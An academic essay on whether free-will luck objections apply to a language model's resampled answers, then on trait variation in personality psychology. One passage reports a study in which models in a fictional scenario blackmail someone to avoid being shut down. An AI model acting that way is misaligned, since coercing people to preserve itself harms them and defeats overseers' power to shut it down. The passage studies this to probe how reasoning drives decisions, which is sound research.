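In *Have Compatibilists Solved the Luck Problem for Libertarians?*, Kearns and Mele (2014) describe Bob, who has agreed to toss a coin at noon to start a school football game. A gambler offers him $50 to wait until 12:02. Bob judges it best to keep his word and does everything he can to talk himself into it, but at noon he decides to wait and to pretend to search his pockets. In another possible world with the same past, his efforts succeed and he decides to toss the coin on time. Kearns and Mele compare him to a random number generator that produced 31 at noon but could have produced 17. If Bob had more control over his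 decision than the machine had over its number, what did the extra control consist of?

They insist that this is a challenge, not an argument that libertarianism is false. Mele compares it to asking a religious believer to explain why a perfect God allows suffering, rather than arguing that there is no God because there is suffering.

Widerker and Schnall think that an argument is still implied. They set it out in twelve steps and object to the combination of two: that an unexplained difference between the worlds is just luck, and that luck excludes control. Together, these imply that there is no control where there is no explanation, and Widerker and Schnall find no defence of that link in Mele. They offer a counterexample in which a man is torn between stealing a necklace and leaving it alone, and decides to steal it. Nothing explains the difference between this world and the one in which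 he walks away, yet he made the decision himself, deliberately, believing that he could decide otherwise. Likewise, at noon Bob either changed his mind or gave in to temptation, and both are things he did, not things he merely watched happen after making his best effort.

Franklin gives another reason to distinguish explanation from control. According to one influential theory, whether anyone can explain why a person did one thing *rather than* another depends partly on what the listener already knows. It would be odd if the person's control over the decision also depended on what the listener knows.

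These replies show that a missing explanation does not prove a lack of control. The necklace example is less convincing as proof that the thief *had* control, because it relies on how his decision felt to him, and the decision might have felt the same if a device in his brain had produced it. Widerker and Schnall consider it inappropriate to demand an explanation of free action in terms of something more basic. Whether that is a fair answer to Mele depends on whether libertarians may take free agency as a starting point, which is disputed.

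### Where the chance comes in

Robert Kane, perhaps the best-known contemporary libertarian, tries to explain how people control undetermined choices. His main example, as Cogley presents it, is a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees someone being attacked. She wants both to help and to get to the meeting. She makes an effort of will to do the right thing, and it is undetermined whether the effort will succeed. Kane thinks that people form their own characters at such moments.

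Kane argues that someone who succeeds despite a chance of failure has still succeeded. An archer with an unsteady hand may miss, but if she hits the target, she has done what she was trying to do. In a later version of Kane's view, the businesswoman makes two efforts at once, one to help and one to go on. Whichever effort succeeds, she does something she was trying to do, for her own reasons and without anyone forcing her. Kane calls this plural voluntary control. Later choices may follow from the character she forms this way, so not every free choice has to be undetermined.

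The archer, however, was aiming at only one target, while the businesswoman was trying just as hard to go on to the meeting as to help. Her effort to help explains why she helped, but nothing explains why that effort succeeded rather than the other. Franklin, himself a libertarian, has a related criticism. He thinks Kane puts chance in the wrong place, after the effort, when she has done all she can and must wait for the result. Franklin would put it earlier, between her reasons and the first thing she does. Her reasons would leave open which effort she makes, but either effort would reliably lead to the matching choice, so the outcome would never depend on chance after she had done her best.

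Franklin argues that four formulations of the luck argument fail, including the Hume–Hobart version and the one based on explanation. In a third, Ishtiyaque Haji argues that an agent lacks control over an undetermined choice because she could not have *ensured* it. Franklin replies that ensuring a choice takes an earlier action that guarantees it. If that earlier action must itself be free, the agent must have ensured it by a still earlier one, and so on forever. Nobody whose life had a beginning could meet this standard, even in a deterministic world, so failing to meet it cannot be a problem specific to undetermined choices.

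Franklin answers the fourth version, the rollback version, by arguing that Alice is able to tell the truth because she does so in plenty of possible situations with the same laws and an Alice sufficiently like the real one. She is able to lie for the same reason. Cogley quotes him as saying that the replays merely describe libertarianism "in a rather colorful way". Cogley also reports Schlosser's answer from an earlier paper, that Alice may have both abilities and still be unable to select which of them to exercise. The gap remains even if it is moved closer to her reasons. Franklin's case succeeds against the Hume–Hobart and ensurance versions. Against the other two, he shows that nobody has *derived* a lack of control from indeterminism, but he does not identify a power to select.

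### The disappearing agent

Pereboom, in *Responsibility, Agency, and the Disappearing Agent Objection*, thinks that this power is the real issue and that talk of luck obscures it. His argument applies only to event-causal libertarians such as Kane and Franklin, who hold that only events, such as an agent's having a certain desire or belief, cause choices. Suppose that a woman's moral motives favour one option, her self-interest favours the other, and the two are equally strong. These events make each decision equally likely, but they don't settle which one occurs. On this view nothing else could settle it, so the agent disappears in the sense that she plays no part in settling her own decision.

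Pereboom uses "settling" to mean determining which option occurs and making the difference to which one does. Evenly balanced motives are the clearest case of motives that fail to settle a choice, but motives that made one option 70% likely would not settle it either.

Mark Balaguer replies with the example of Ralph, who is torn between staying in Mayberry, where he hopes to marry, and moving to New York, where he hopes to star on Broadway. However often God replays the scene, Ralph himself chooses, consciously and on purpose, and Balaguer thinks nobody could hope for more control over a torn decision. Randolph Clarke adds that Ralph settles the matter *by deciding*, since nothing more is needed at that moment. Pereboom answers that Ralph's making the decision and the decision's occurring are the same event, so one cannot cause the other. Event-causal libertarians explain control in terms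 of causes, and the only available causes are Ralph's competing motives.

Other libertarians think that the agent herself, as a lasting thing and not a series of events, causes her free choices. This view, called agent-causation, may answer Pereboom's objection but not Mele's. Even if Alice herself causes her choice, there is another world with the same past in which she causes a different one, so Mele's problem of present luck still arises. But Pereboom holds that she now settles which choice occurs, so the choice is not lucky in a way that removes her responsibility, though he admits that this is controversial. Schlosser considers agent-causation a credible reply with a major drawback, because many things cause events without controlling them, and its proponents simply stipulate that this kind of causing is control.

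| Argument | What seems to be missing | Whom it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | A way for the choice to be more than an outcome with certain odds | All who think free choices are undetermined, including believers in agent-causation |
| Present luck | Something before the choice that accounts for its going one way and not the other | The same group |
| Disappearing agent | Something that settles the choice once the motives have had their effect | Event-causal libertarians only |

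### When a readiness to choose differently impairs control

All three arguments treat the possibility of choosing differently as equally troubling in everyone, but Cogley thinks how troubling it is depends on the person. He compares three people who come across an assault on the way to a meeting. Each stops to help, and none was causally determined to.

Anne is torn. She thinks she has about as much reason to help as to go on, and she helps in about half of the replays. Jan also helps in about half, but she firmly believes she should help, has resolved to always do so, and is ashamed of caring about promotion. Stan has the same convictions as Jan and helps in 978 replays out of 1,000.

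Cogley argues that only Jan's control is seriously impaired, because the frequencies match Anne's and Stan's commitments but not hers. Jan would be horrified to learn how often she walks past, whereas Anne would not be surprised. On this view, control depends on how well the pattern of choices fits what the person values, and an even split can fit perfectly. Anne's control is intact, but she deserves less praise than Stan because her concern for the victim is only moderate.

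Cogley concedes that Anne cannot select which option she takes on the actual occasion, so he doesn't supply the power that Schlosser says is missing. Instead, he offers a different account of control, which applies to the whole pattern of what someone would do. This account is awkward for libertarians. Stan's control seems to improve as his score rises from 978 towards 1,000, but if it reached 1,000 because his convictions determined his choice, libertarians would have to say that the choice wasn't free. Cogley acknowledges the difficulty and simply assumes, as libertarians do, that having a real alternative adds to a person's control.

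### Why compatibilist help does not rescue libertarians

Most compatibilists today think that people can be responsible whether or not determinism is true. On one such view, responding to reasons in the right way is enough to make a person responsible. If compatibilists can explain why chance doesn't undermine responsibility, libertarians might be able to use the same explanation. Kearns and Mele examine two proposals of this kind and reject both.

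John Fischer imagines a man who deliberates and raises his hand in a deterministic world, with whatever responsibility requires in place. Fischer then moves him to an undetermined world containing a random machine. The machine has a 50% chance of taking over his brain and stopping him, but it stays idle. Fischer argues that an idle machine surely can't remove the man's responsibility, even though it was chance that he raised his hand. Kearns and Mele reply that the machine would have needed time to interfere, so the two outcomes would have differed *before* the choice, whereas Mele's problem concerns worlds with no earlier difference. Once it is too late for the machine to act, the choice is either determined or still open. If it is determined, typical libertarians will deny that it is directly free. If it is open, the original problem remains.

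Manuel Vargas argues that people may fairly hold someone responsible for an undetermined choice if the practices of praise and blame are justified, for instance because those practices help people become more responsive to moral considerations. Kearns and Mele invent a philosopher called Schmargas, who repeats the argument almost word for word with "determined" in place of "undetermined". His version is as good as the original, and it supports compatibilism. A libertarian who borrows Vargas's argument therefore has to explain why Schmargas is wrong.

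More fundamentally, borrowing fails because the two sides need to show different things. Kearns and Mele distinguish a strong luck problem, on which undetermined choices of this kind rule out responsibility, from a weak one, on which they provide no more responsibility than determined choices do. A compatibilist who has answered the strong problem can accept the weak one. A libertarian cannot, because she believes people in a deterministic world are responsible for nothing. If indeterminism adds no responsibility, people in an undetermined world are responsible for nothing either. She therefore has to show that indeterminism gives people some control they would otherwise lack, which compatibilists have no reason to show.

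### One choice and the character behind it

Even if the luck objection succeeds, it shows only that Alice lacked the control needed to choose freely between lying and telling the truth on one occasion, and that she may therefore not be responsible for having done one rather than the other. Schlosser says explicitly that Alice did not lack control altogether. If her reasons made honesty more likely and then caused her to tell the truth, she exercised the kind of control that consists in acting for reasons, even though she lacked control over which of the open options she took.

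The objection is consistent with Alice having a character. In fact, the rollback argument requires her to be the same person, with the same convictions and weaknesses, at the start of every replay. If her character changed between replays, the change might explain her different choices, and they would no longer look like chance. Mele's two worlds must likewise contain the same Joe until the moment he decides.

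Hobart comes closest to a conclusion about character, since he says that an act, in so far as it is undetermined, does not express the person at all. But if Alice's honesty makes her 70% likely to tell the truth, that likelihood comes from her, and it is one of the tendencies that make up her character by his own definition. A single choice would reveal little about her honesty, because a much less honest person might also have told the truth that day. The frequency of her truth-telling over a thousand replays would be the best evidence anyone could have of how honest she is, even though that same frequency makes each choice look like chance.

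## Whether resampling a model repeats the luck objection

Nobody can return Alice to the moment before she chose, but the doctor can do nearly that with a language model. Each time she sends her prompt in a new conversation, the network starts again from the same probabilities, with no record of its earlier answers, so its 20 answers are in effect 20 replays of one choice. The split in those answers also matches van Inwagen's first version of the example. Cogley points out that van Inwagen initially describes Alice telling the truth in 70% of the replays, before turning to an even split as the simplest case.

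### The argument, premise by premise

Buchak reduces the rollback argument to three premises, and each has a counterpart for the doctor's prompt.

| Alice | The doctor's model |
|---|---|
| If her choice is undetermined, the share of lies would settle near some number as the replays add up. | The share of "hide" answers settles near some number as the draws add up. |
| If the share would settle, lying had a definite probability before she chose. | "Hide" had a definite probability before the draw. |
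| An act with a definite probability beforehand is not free. | The model does not control which of the two answers comes out. |

Buchak doubts the first premise because Alice's choice may have no fixed probability, and she adds that nobody could test whether it does, even in principle. This doubt does not apply to the model, because the network and the decoder fix the probabilities at 0.70 and 0.30 before each draw. To produce the series Buchak imagines, which never settles, the model would soon have to answer "hide" 90 times in a row, and the probability of that is $0.3^{90}$, or about one in $10^{47}$.

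The second premise also becomes simpler. An observer of Alice has to infer the probability from the replays, but anyone who runs an open model can read the probability of a one-word answer directly from the network's output, without sampling.

Resampling differs from a true rollback in that the doctor restores only the prompt, not the state of the server's random number generator. If God returned the universe to the moment before the seventh answer, the generator would return to its old state too. Its sequence is a calculation, so the seventh answer would be the same in every replay. Ordinary sampling therefore doesn't involve the "ground-floor" chance van Inwagen has in mind, which no further fact could remove. This makes little difference to the question of control, because the generator's next number has nothing to do with honesty or illness, and the network has no influence over it.

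In Alice's case, the third premise is the disputed one. Shabo notes that a libertarian can at least say that human choices do not come from a known randomising device, whereas the colour of Clara's lamp does. The model's answers do come from such a device, because an engineer installed it. If the seventh answer was "hide" and the eighth "tell", nothing in the network accounts for the difference. Keshet (2026) writes in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". The luck objection is therefore stronger against a single sampled answer than against Alice.

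### From a lucky answer to an absent value

The argument so far is about control over one answer. A sceptic needs a further premise to conclude that the model does not value honesty, such as that a system holds a value only if the value determines every choice it is relevant to.

That premise is far too strong. Cogley's Stan stops to help the victim in 978 replays out of 1,000. He had a 2.2% chance of walking on each time, so by this standard he does not value helping people. A libertarian who accepted the premise would have to say that nobody's free choices ever come from their values.

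The premise also confuses two things the doctor might want to explain: why the seventh answer was "hide", and why the odds favoured "tell" by seven to three. Luck explains only the first. The network computed the odds from the prompt, using weights that training had shaped. If the model values honesty, that value helps explain the odds.

A more modest sceptic might say only that a lucky answer is poor evidence of a value, which is true of one answer. Imagine a model that leans the other way from the doctor's and answers "hide" 70% of the time. A single "tell" is only 7/3 times as likely to come from the doctor's model as from this one, but 14 "tell" and six "hide" answers are $(7/3)^8$, or nearly 900, times as likely. Each answer was a matter of luck, but together they show almost beyond doubt which answer the doctor's model leans towards. They don't show whether honesty is the reason.

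### The greedy-decoding test

If chance prevents the model from having a value, removing chance should give it one. When the doctor sets the temperature to 0, the model answers "tell" 20 times out of 20. On the sceptic's view, she has given the model a value by changing the temperature, without changing its weights.

Reusing one seed also removes the variation, but the seed then determines whether all 20 answers are "tell" or "hide". If removing chance created values, the doctor could make the model value honesty or secrecy by choosing the seed.

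At a temperature of 0.1, the model picks "hide" about once in 4,800 draws. A sceptic could again reply that the claim is about the weights and settings together, but it would be odd to say that the model values nothing at this setting and values honesty at temperature 0. The settings differ in how often the model departs from "tell", and that frequency changes gradually with temperature.

The test resembles John Fischer's thought experiment about an idle random machine, in reverse. Cogley objects that when such a machine does operate, it pre-empts the man's own choice. The sampler has no original choice to pre-empt, because without a decoder of some kind the network produces only probabilities and no answer.

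The sceptic can reasonably reply that the greedy-decoding test creates only the appearance of a value, because greedy decoding can make a near tie look like a firm conviction. A model that gave "tell" a probability of 0.501 and "hide" 0.499 would also answer "tell" 20 times out of 20 at temperature 0. Yet it would be close to indifferent, like the model split between eggs and butter in the example from Joshi and colleagues.

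That is right about greedy decoding, but accepting it means giving up the claim that chance removes values. The near-tied model lacks a value even at temperature 0, where no draw takes place, because it has almost no margin between the two options. Its scores for "tell" and "hide" differ by only 0.004, compared with about 0.85 in the doctor's model. Greedy decoding hides this difference, but 1,000 draws at temperature 1 would reveal it, with about 700 "tell" answers from the doctor's model and about 501 from the near-tied one.

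### Chance before judgement

When a model gives a one-word answer, chance enters only at the last step, when the word is sampled. A reasoning model may sample hundreds of tokens before it reaches a verdict, so chance can enter much earlier. Libertarians about free will have long argued about where in a decision chance would do least harm, and Dennett reviews the possible places in *On Giving Libertarians What They Say They Want* (1978).

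He begins with a machine he calls an answer box. Someone uses it to answer simple questions such as "Do fish swim?", and once a minute a radioactive source determines whether she must press buttons with her fingers or pedals with her feet. We can predict that she will answer yes even though nobody can predict which limb she will use. Much of the variation between a model's answers is equally harmless. For example, "I would tell her" and "She ought to know" give the doctor the same advice.

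At the other extreme, chance might affect a person's choice after they have deliberated and found the best course of action. Dennett thinks it would be "insane to hope" for that.

Dennett's own proposal has two stages. First, a person's mind generates considerations, and chance may affect which ones occur to her. She then discards the irrelevant ones, weighs the rest and decides. In his example, Jones has a week to choose between jobs at the University of Chicago and Swarthmore. Six considerations occur to her, and on that basis she accepts Swarthmore by telephone. Then she thinks of a seventh, which would have tipped her towards Chicago. Someone who knew all her beliefs and preferences could not have predicted her decision without also knowing what would occur to her that week. Yet either decision would have made sense afterwards, because she would have had a reason for it. Dennett adds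 that a moral education can make some considerations more likely, though not certain, to come to mind. Training plausibly does the same for a model.

The proposal does not get rid of luck. If God replayed the week, Jones would go to Chicago in every replay where the seventh consideration came in time, and she doesn't control when it comes. But the replays would now differ before she decided, in a way that is relevant to her decision. Alfred Mele's puzzle about present luck assumes that they don't.

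### Two ways to reach 70%

Suppose the doctor's prompt includes the patient's notes, and one line records that she asked years ago to hear everything about her health. A model could answer "tell" 70% of the time in two very different ways.

- **The bare toss.** The model writes no reasoning. The network processes the whole prompt, gives "tell" a probability of 0.70, and the sampler picks a word.
- **The recalled wish.** The model reasons before it answers. In 70% of draws the reasoning brings up the patient's request, and the model then answers "tell" 97% of the time. In the other 30% the reasoning never mentions it, and the model answers "tell" only 7% of the time.

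The overall rate for the recalled wish is also 70%:

$$0.7 \times 0.97 + 0.3 \times 0.07 = 0.679 + 0.021 = 0.70$$

In 1,000 draws, the model that reasons would on average give these answers:

| Reasoning | "Tell" | "Hide" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brings up the request | 679 | 21 | 700 |
| Leaves it out | 21 | 279 | 300 |
| All draws | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The doctor cannot distinguish the two cases by their verdicts alone, but she can by keeping everything up to the final word and redrawing only that word. She would get "tell" 70% of the time again with the bare toss, but 97% or 7% of the time with the recalled wish, depending on which reasoning she had kept.

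Reasons play a larger part in the recalled-wish case than in the bare-toss case. If the doctor asks why a particular answer was "hide", there is usually a relevant explanation, since 279 of the 300 "hide" answers follow reasoning that overlooked the request. With the bare toss, she could find only that the generator's number was above 0.70. She can also correct the model that reasons. If she draws attention to the request so that the reasoning always considers it, the rate of "tell" should rise to about 97%. Changing the prompt might move the probability just as far in the bare-toss case, because the network responds to the prompt. But unless the new probability was close to 0 or 1, the sampler would still determine the answer after the weighing was over.

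The recalled wish still reflects badly on the model, because a human adviser who overlooked the patient's request three times in ten would be careless, however much she cared about honesty. Most of the "hide" answers reflect poor attention, so the 70% is a bad measure of how the model weighs the request, and the contrast between 97% and 7% is a much better one.

### What real reasoning looks like

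Experiments on reasoning models suggest that chance usually affects the answer well before the last word. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut off the reasoning of three models after each sentence and made them answer immediately. Confidence in the eventual answer tended to jump at a single sentence. For gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems, the biggest jump was typically 4.6 times the next biggest. The biggest jump came after 43–68% of the reasoning in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the task, and after 13–23% in a model from Google's Gemma family. Later sentences had little effect, even when they seemed to express doubt or recheck the result.

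Scalena and colleagues then altered a fifth of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the changes came before the jump and in 95% when they came after it. A random draw can therefore change the answer early in the reasoning but rarely does so later. The results may differ for moral questions, because the tasks were all in mathematics, logic and science, and the researchers kept only cases in which reasoning had made a clear difference.

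An early jump does not by itself show that the answer was based on reasons. In the doctor's example, the decisive sentence might be "She once asked to hear everything", which gives a reason for telling her. It might also be "I lean towards telling her", which the sampler happened to pick and the model then defended for a page. In the second case, chance would have settled the answer partway through the text.

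In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) examined what the influential sentences in a model's reasoning were about. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a candidate for an IT job, using prompts on which it said yes 46% of the time on average. They generated 500 chains of reasoning per prompt, restarted the model from each sentence, and measured how the rate of yes changed after each kind of sentence appeared. Sentences that described the candidate as overqualified made a yes less likely, and sentences about skills unrelated to the job, such as speaking Spanish, often did too. This is close to what Dennett described, because the considerations that happened to come up affected the decision.

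They also found that changing the name on a résumé to suggest a different ethnicity or gender affected which considerations came up, even though reasoning of this kind almost never mentions ethnicity or gender. This means prejudice can affect which reasons come up at the first stage. If a patient's name lowered the chance of recalling her request from 70% to 60%, the rate of "tell" would fall to 61%, and the doctor would see nothing wrong in any single piece of reasoning.

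A reason in the text may also have no effect on the decision. Macar and colleagues tested four models in a fictional scenario in which a model can blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Some of the reasoning included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". When they resampled until such ideas were gone from the reasoning, the rate of blackmail barely changed. Sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. To find out whether the patient's request affected the decision, the doctor therefore has to remove it from the reasoning, make sure it does not reappear in other words, and see whether the rate of "tell" falls from 97% towards 7%.

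### Whether the sampler belongs to the agent

If the sampler is part of the agent, a toss might count as something the agent does. The usual reasons for excluding the sampler are not decisive. One is that it sits outside the network, but location does not settle the matter, since Shabo's implant was inside Clara's head and its effects were still not her doing. The other is that its numbers are only pseudorandom, but Dennett points out that a programmer who asks for random numbers needs only numbers without a pattern. A fully deterministic generator can supply them, and he thinks his two-stage account would work just as well with one.

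List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, would also look past the generator's mechanics. He argues that a system described as an agent can have several options open to it even if every step of its program is determined, because that description leaves out details such as the exact state of each circuit. He attributes free will to the whole system, just as people attribute it to a person rather than to her brain. This seems to make the sampler part of the agent, but List also requires control. An agent's intention controls an action only if she would not have acted without it, and would act the same way with it in similar circumstances. The bare toss fails this requirement because the same internal state comes before both "tell" and "hide", so the system does not control what the sampler picks, even if the sampler is part of the system. Taking the patient's request into account comes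 much closer to meeting the requirement, since the model answers "tell" 97% of the time when it does so and 7% when it doesn't.

Another question is whether a model can use its sampler deliberately. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, tested this by asking models to pick values at random with stated probabilities. They call the sampling step "external to the model", and their results suggest that models have little control over it. When asked for digits from 0 to 9 with equal probability, every model they tested was strongly biased toward some digits. Qwen3-8B, made to answer without reasoning, gave one digit a probability of 66% and another 31%. Before its later training stages, the same model gave each digit between 5% and 14%. Changing the temperature did not solve the problem.

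The failure has practical consequences. Gu and colleagues told three Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one at random, with equal probability, on each of 1,024 separate requests. An attacker who knew which server a model inspected least and targeted it would succeed at least 97% of the time, compared with 75% if the model had chosen servers with equal probability.

The models did much better when the prompt supplied the randomness. Given the number 0.639 and seven colours, Qwen3-32B divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts and correctly picked the fifth colour, purple. Models could also imitate a simple random number generator when given its code and a seed, but the bias returned when they had to generate the seed themselves. They could handle the probabilities and the calculation, but could not produce the random starting point.

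People are also bad at producing random sequences, so this failure doesn't show that models are not agents. But it does give the doctor a reason not to read her 70% as a considered policy, as if the model had judged the case to be 70–30 and divided its answers accordingly. A model that tried to follow such a policy would probably miss the target. The frequencies of torn Anne's choices in Cogley's example match how she weighs her reasons, but we can't assume that a model's frequencies reflect its reasons in this way.

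Models also seem to have little information about their own samplers. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes asking a Gemini model to estimate its sampling temperature. The model usually replied that it didn't have one, and sometimes answered as if the question were about body temperature. This is weak evidence for excluding the sampler, because people know nothing about the electrical noise in their own neurons either.

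The best argument for including the sampler is that, in longer answers, each token it picks becomes input to the network and affects what the network produces next. Training can also involve the sampler. During reinforcement learning, the model generates answers by sampling, and training makes the successful ones more likely, so the weights of a reasoning model have adapted to working with a sampler. Keshet writes that developers do not use sampling in training, which is true of the first phase, when a model learns to predict existing text, but not of this later one.

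The sampler's role depends on whether the network can respond to the draw. In a one-word answer, the network can't respond, so it makes sense to look for the value in the probabilities and treat the sampler as outside the agent. In a reasoned answer, the sampler works more like Dennett's generator of considerations. It may produce a poor argument for secrecy, but the network can still reject that argument in the next sentence.

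## How psychologists treat variation within one person

People also act differently on different occasions. A man who talks to everyone at a party may hardly speak in a seminar the next morning, and an honest woman sometimes lies. When psychologists first measured this variation, many concluded that personality traits do not exist, much as the sceptic concludes that the doctor's model has no values. Most specialists now think that people can have lasting traits even though their behaviour varies widely. Their reasons help show how much behaviour can vary while still reflecting a trait or a value, and we should not require models to be more consistent than people are.

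### The person-situation dispute

William Fleeson, in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* (2004), describes the two sides of that debate. One held that behaviour comes largely from a person's traits, so each person acts much the same way most of the time, apart from sensible adjustments to circumstances. The other held that the immediate situation matters most. On that view, there is little point in calling someone extraverted if he acts introverted about as often as he acts extraverted, and psychologists should study how people perceive situations and react to them.

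A defender of traits can reply that the man from the party may still be the most talkative person in the seminar, even if everyone there talks less. Researchers test this by correlating people's behaviour in one situation with their behaviour in another. A correlation near 1 means people rank in much the same order in both situations, and a correlation of 0 means their rank in one doesn't help predict their rank in the other. In 1968, Walter Mischel reviewed several such studies, including Hartshorne and May's work on deceit from the 1920s, and found correlations no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4. If talkativeness follows a bell curve, a correlation of 0.35 gives someone from the more talkative half of the party about a 61% chance of being in the more talkative half of the seminar, compared with 50% by chance alone.

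Interactionists took a middle position. They agreed that situations matter most, but held that people differ in how they react to them. One person might be talkative among friends and quiet among strangers, and another the reverse. The two could be equally talkative on average and still have different personalities.

### Two to three weeks of everyday life

*Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (Fleeson, 2001) reports three studies that followed people through their daily lives for two to three weeks. Several times a day, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well each of five traits described their current behaviour, a method known as experience sampling. The traits were extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and intellect, a version of the "Big Five" that many psychologists regard as the broadest dimensions of personality. The ratings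 show how often each person acted at each level of each trait.

Fleeson's results supported both sides. The typical participant regularly showed nearly every level of every trait. A person's behaviour varied more from moment to moment than average behaviour varied between people, and about as much as the person's moods did. But participants' averages for one week typically correlated at around 0.9 with their averages for another, which is among the highest correlations in psychology.

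A simple calculation reconciles the two findings. Suppose that the variance between people's averages is 1 and the variance of each person's ratings around her own average is 3. Single ratings from different weeks would then correlate at only 0.25. If everyone makes five ratings a day, a weekly average combines 35 of them, which reduces the within-person variance from 3 to 3/35, or about 0.09. The weekly averages would correlate at about 1/1.09, or 0.92, provided that the ratings vary independently. The assumed ratio is realistic, since lasting differences between people account for 18% to 33% of the variance in momentary Big Five behaviour, according to intraclass correlations cited in *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*.

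The 0.9 correlation must reflect lasting differences between Fleeson's participants, because averaging alone could not have produced it. If a hundred people each rolled an ordinary die 35 times a week, every weekly average would be close to 3.5. But someone with a slightly high average one week would be no more likely than anyone else to have one the next, so the correlation between weeks would be about zero.

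How much people differ from one another, compared with how much each person varies, depends on whom researchers study and what they measure. In *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, differences between people accounted for 54–67% of the variance in trait-related experiences and 31–55% of the variance in behaviours. There is therefore no single figure for human variation that could serve as a limit for models. Still, large variation within a person is common enough to rule out requiring a trait to show on every occasion, because hardly anyone in Fleeson's studies would then have one.

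### Whether people really vary that much

Self-ratings might vary because participants use the scale carelessly, even if their behaviour stays much the same. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) describes a study that checked for this. Participants rated their own behaviour after each of several activities, using words that represented the five traits, and two observers rated them with the same words. The two sets of ratings agreed substantially, and when participants reported a change in their behaviour between activities, the observers' ratings tended to change too. Careless self-rating could not have caused the change in the observers' ratings.

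The variation also follows patterns. In Fleeson's studies, people's extraversion depended partly on the time of day and on how many others were present. Participants differed in how strongly they reacted to these cues, which helped explain why some people's extraversion varied more than others'. How much each person varied was fairly stable. The study of older adults found the same for neurotic, extraverted and open experiences. The amount of variation in one week correlated at 0.67 to 0.82 with the amount in the next, while the averages correlated at 0.93 to 0.96.

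### Traits as distributions

Fleeson concluded that psychologists should think of a trait as a density distribution of states. A state is how a person behaves at one moment, and the distribution shows how often she is in each state. Its average shows her typical level of the trait, and its spread shows how much she varies. Its skew shows whether she departs further from the average in one direction, as a usually calm person who occasionally panics might. *How Stable, Really?* describes later studies by Fleeson and Patrick Gallagher in which people's scores on ordinary personality questionnaires predicted their average behavior, although "the typical individual routinely and regularly expressed most levels of most states".

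The doctor's model also has a distribution, but with only two possible answers, its average determines its spread. Any model that answers "tell" 70% of the time has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. On a seven-point scale, by contrast, two people can both average 5 for frankness while one stays near 5 and the other moves between 3 and 7. To see such differences between models, the doctor would have to ask for graded answers, such as a rating from 1 to 7 of how strongly she should lean towards telling the patient.

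A low average can also mislead, because some traits show only when the occasion arises. *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being*, a diary study, applies the idea of distributions to virtues and distinguishes "tonic" strengths, which people can show at almost any time, from "phasic" ones, which depend on particular circumstances. Bravery is a good example of a phasic strength, since a firefighter who acts bravely on three days in a month may have faced danger on only those three. Similarly, if a model rarely mentions honesty in conversations about recipes, we can't conclude that it places little value on honesty.

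A distribution describes what someone does without explaining it. *Whole trait theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2015) therefore divides a trait into two joined parts. The descriptive part is the distribution of a person's states, and the explanatory part is the set of psychological mechanisms that produce them, including her goals, her beliefs and how she interprets her situation.

Two nurses might each be frank with patients 70% of the time, the first whenever she thinks the patient wants to know and the second whenever her supervisor is in the room. Their distributions are identical until the supervisor goes on holiday, when only the second nurse becomes less frank. Most people would say that only the first nurse values honesty, but nobody could have learned this from the original distributions. The doctor's 14 answers of "tell" likewise belong to the descriptive part.

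In *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026) apply Whole Trait Theory to language models. They gave a model a description of someone high or low in a trait, such as "energetic, sociable, talkative, and enthusiastic", and had it play that same person in four settings: small talk, a dispute over a refund, a joint decision about which artworks to save from a fire, and a conversation with someone in distress. Another language model then rated the personality the first one displayed. The high and low versions differed most clearly in small talk and the artwork task, and less clearly in the refund dispute and the emotional conversation.

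Han and colleagues suggest that this may be human-like flexibility rather than inconsistency. That is plausible, since an extravert also stops joking when a friend is crying. However, people's states also vary because each person has her own goals and habits of interpretation, and it is unclear whether a model following a one-line character description has anything equivalent. It might write what any outgoing character would probably say in each setting. The study also varied the situation, so it has little bearing on answers that differ when the situation stays the same.

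### Dividing a score into trait, state and error

Latent state-trait theory, which Rolf Steyer and colleagues developed, adds something that a distribution of ratings leaves out: the possibility that some of the variation is a fault in the measurement. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, write the basic equation as

$$\psi_{u,c} = \tau_u + \sigma_{u,c} + \epsilon_{u,c}$$

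Here $\psi_{u,c}$ is the score of person $u$ in context $c$. The trait component $\tau_u$ is the same for that person in every context. The state component $\sigma_{u,c}$ is how much context $c$ raises or lowers the person's score, and $\epsilon_{u,c}$ is measurement error.

Suppose the first nurse usually rates her frankness at 5.5 out of 7. On one ward round, an anxious family makes her more guarded, which takes off 1 point. She also misreads the scale, which adds 0.5. She records 5.0, and nobody can recover the three components from that number alone. Ratings from many rounds would show that she usually scores about 5.5. A separate measure from the same round would help distinguish the effect of the family from the error in reading the scale. If it is also low, the round probably did make her more guarded. If it is close to 5.5, the first rating was probably faulty.

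Harry and colleagues applied the equation to Reddit. For each of 1,667 users, they chose three posts from different forums and scored each post on 26 dimensions, including the ten types of value in Shalom Schwartz's survey, such as benevolence, power and security. On average, lasting differences between users accounted for 26–28% of the variance, and the share was similar for values, personality and attitudes to risk. The remaining 72–74% was within users, and the researchers interpret most of it as the effect of context.

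If that were right, what people seem to care about would depend mainly on where they are writing. But the study has only one post per user in each forum, so it cannot separate state from error, and the 72–74% includes both. The scores are also indirect. The researchers extracted features from each post in two ways, and each time had a language model, GPT-4o, fill in the questionnaires as if it were the post's author. For the same dimension, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of only 0.06.

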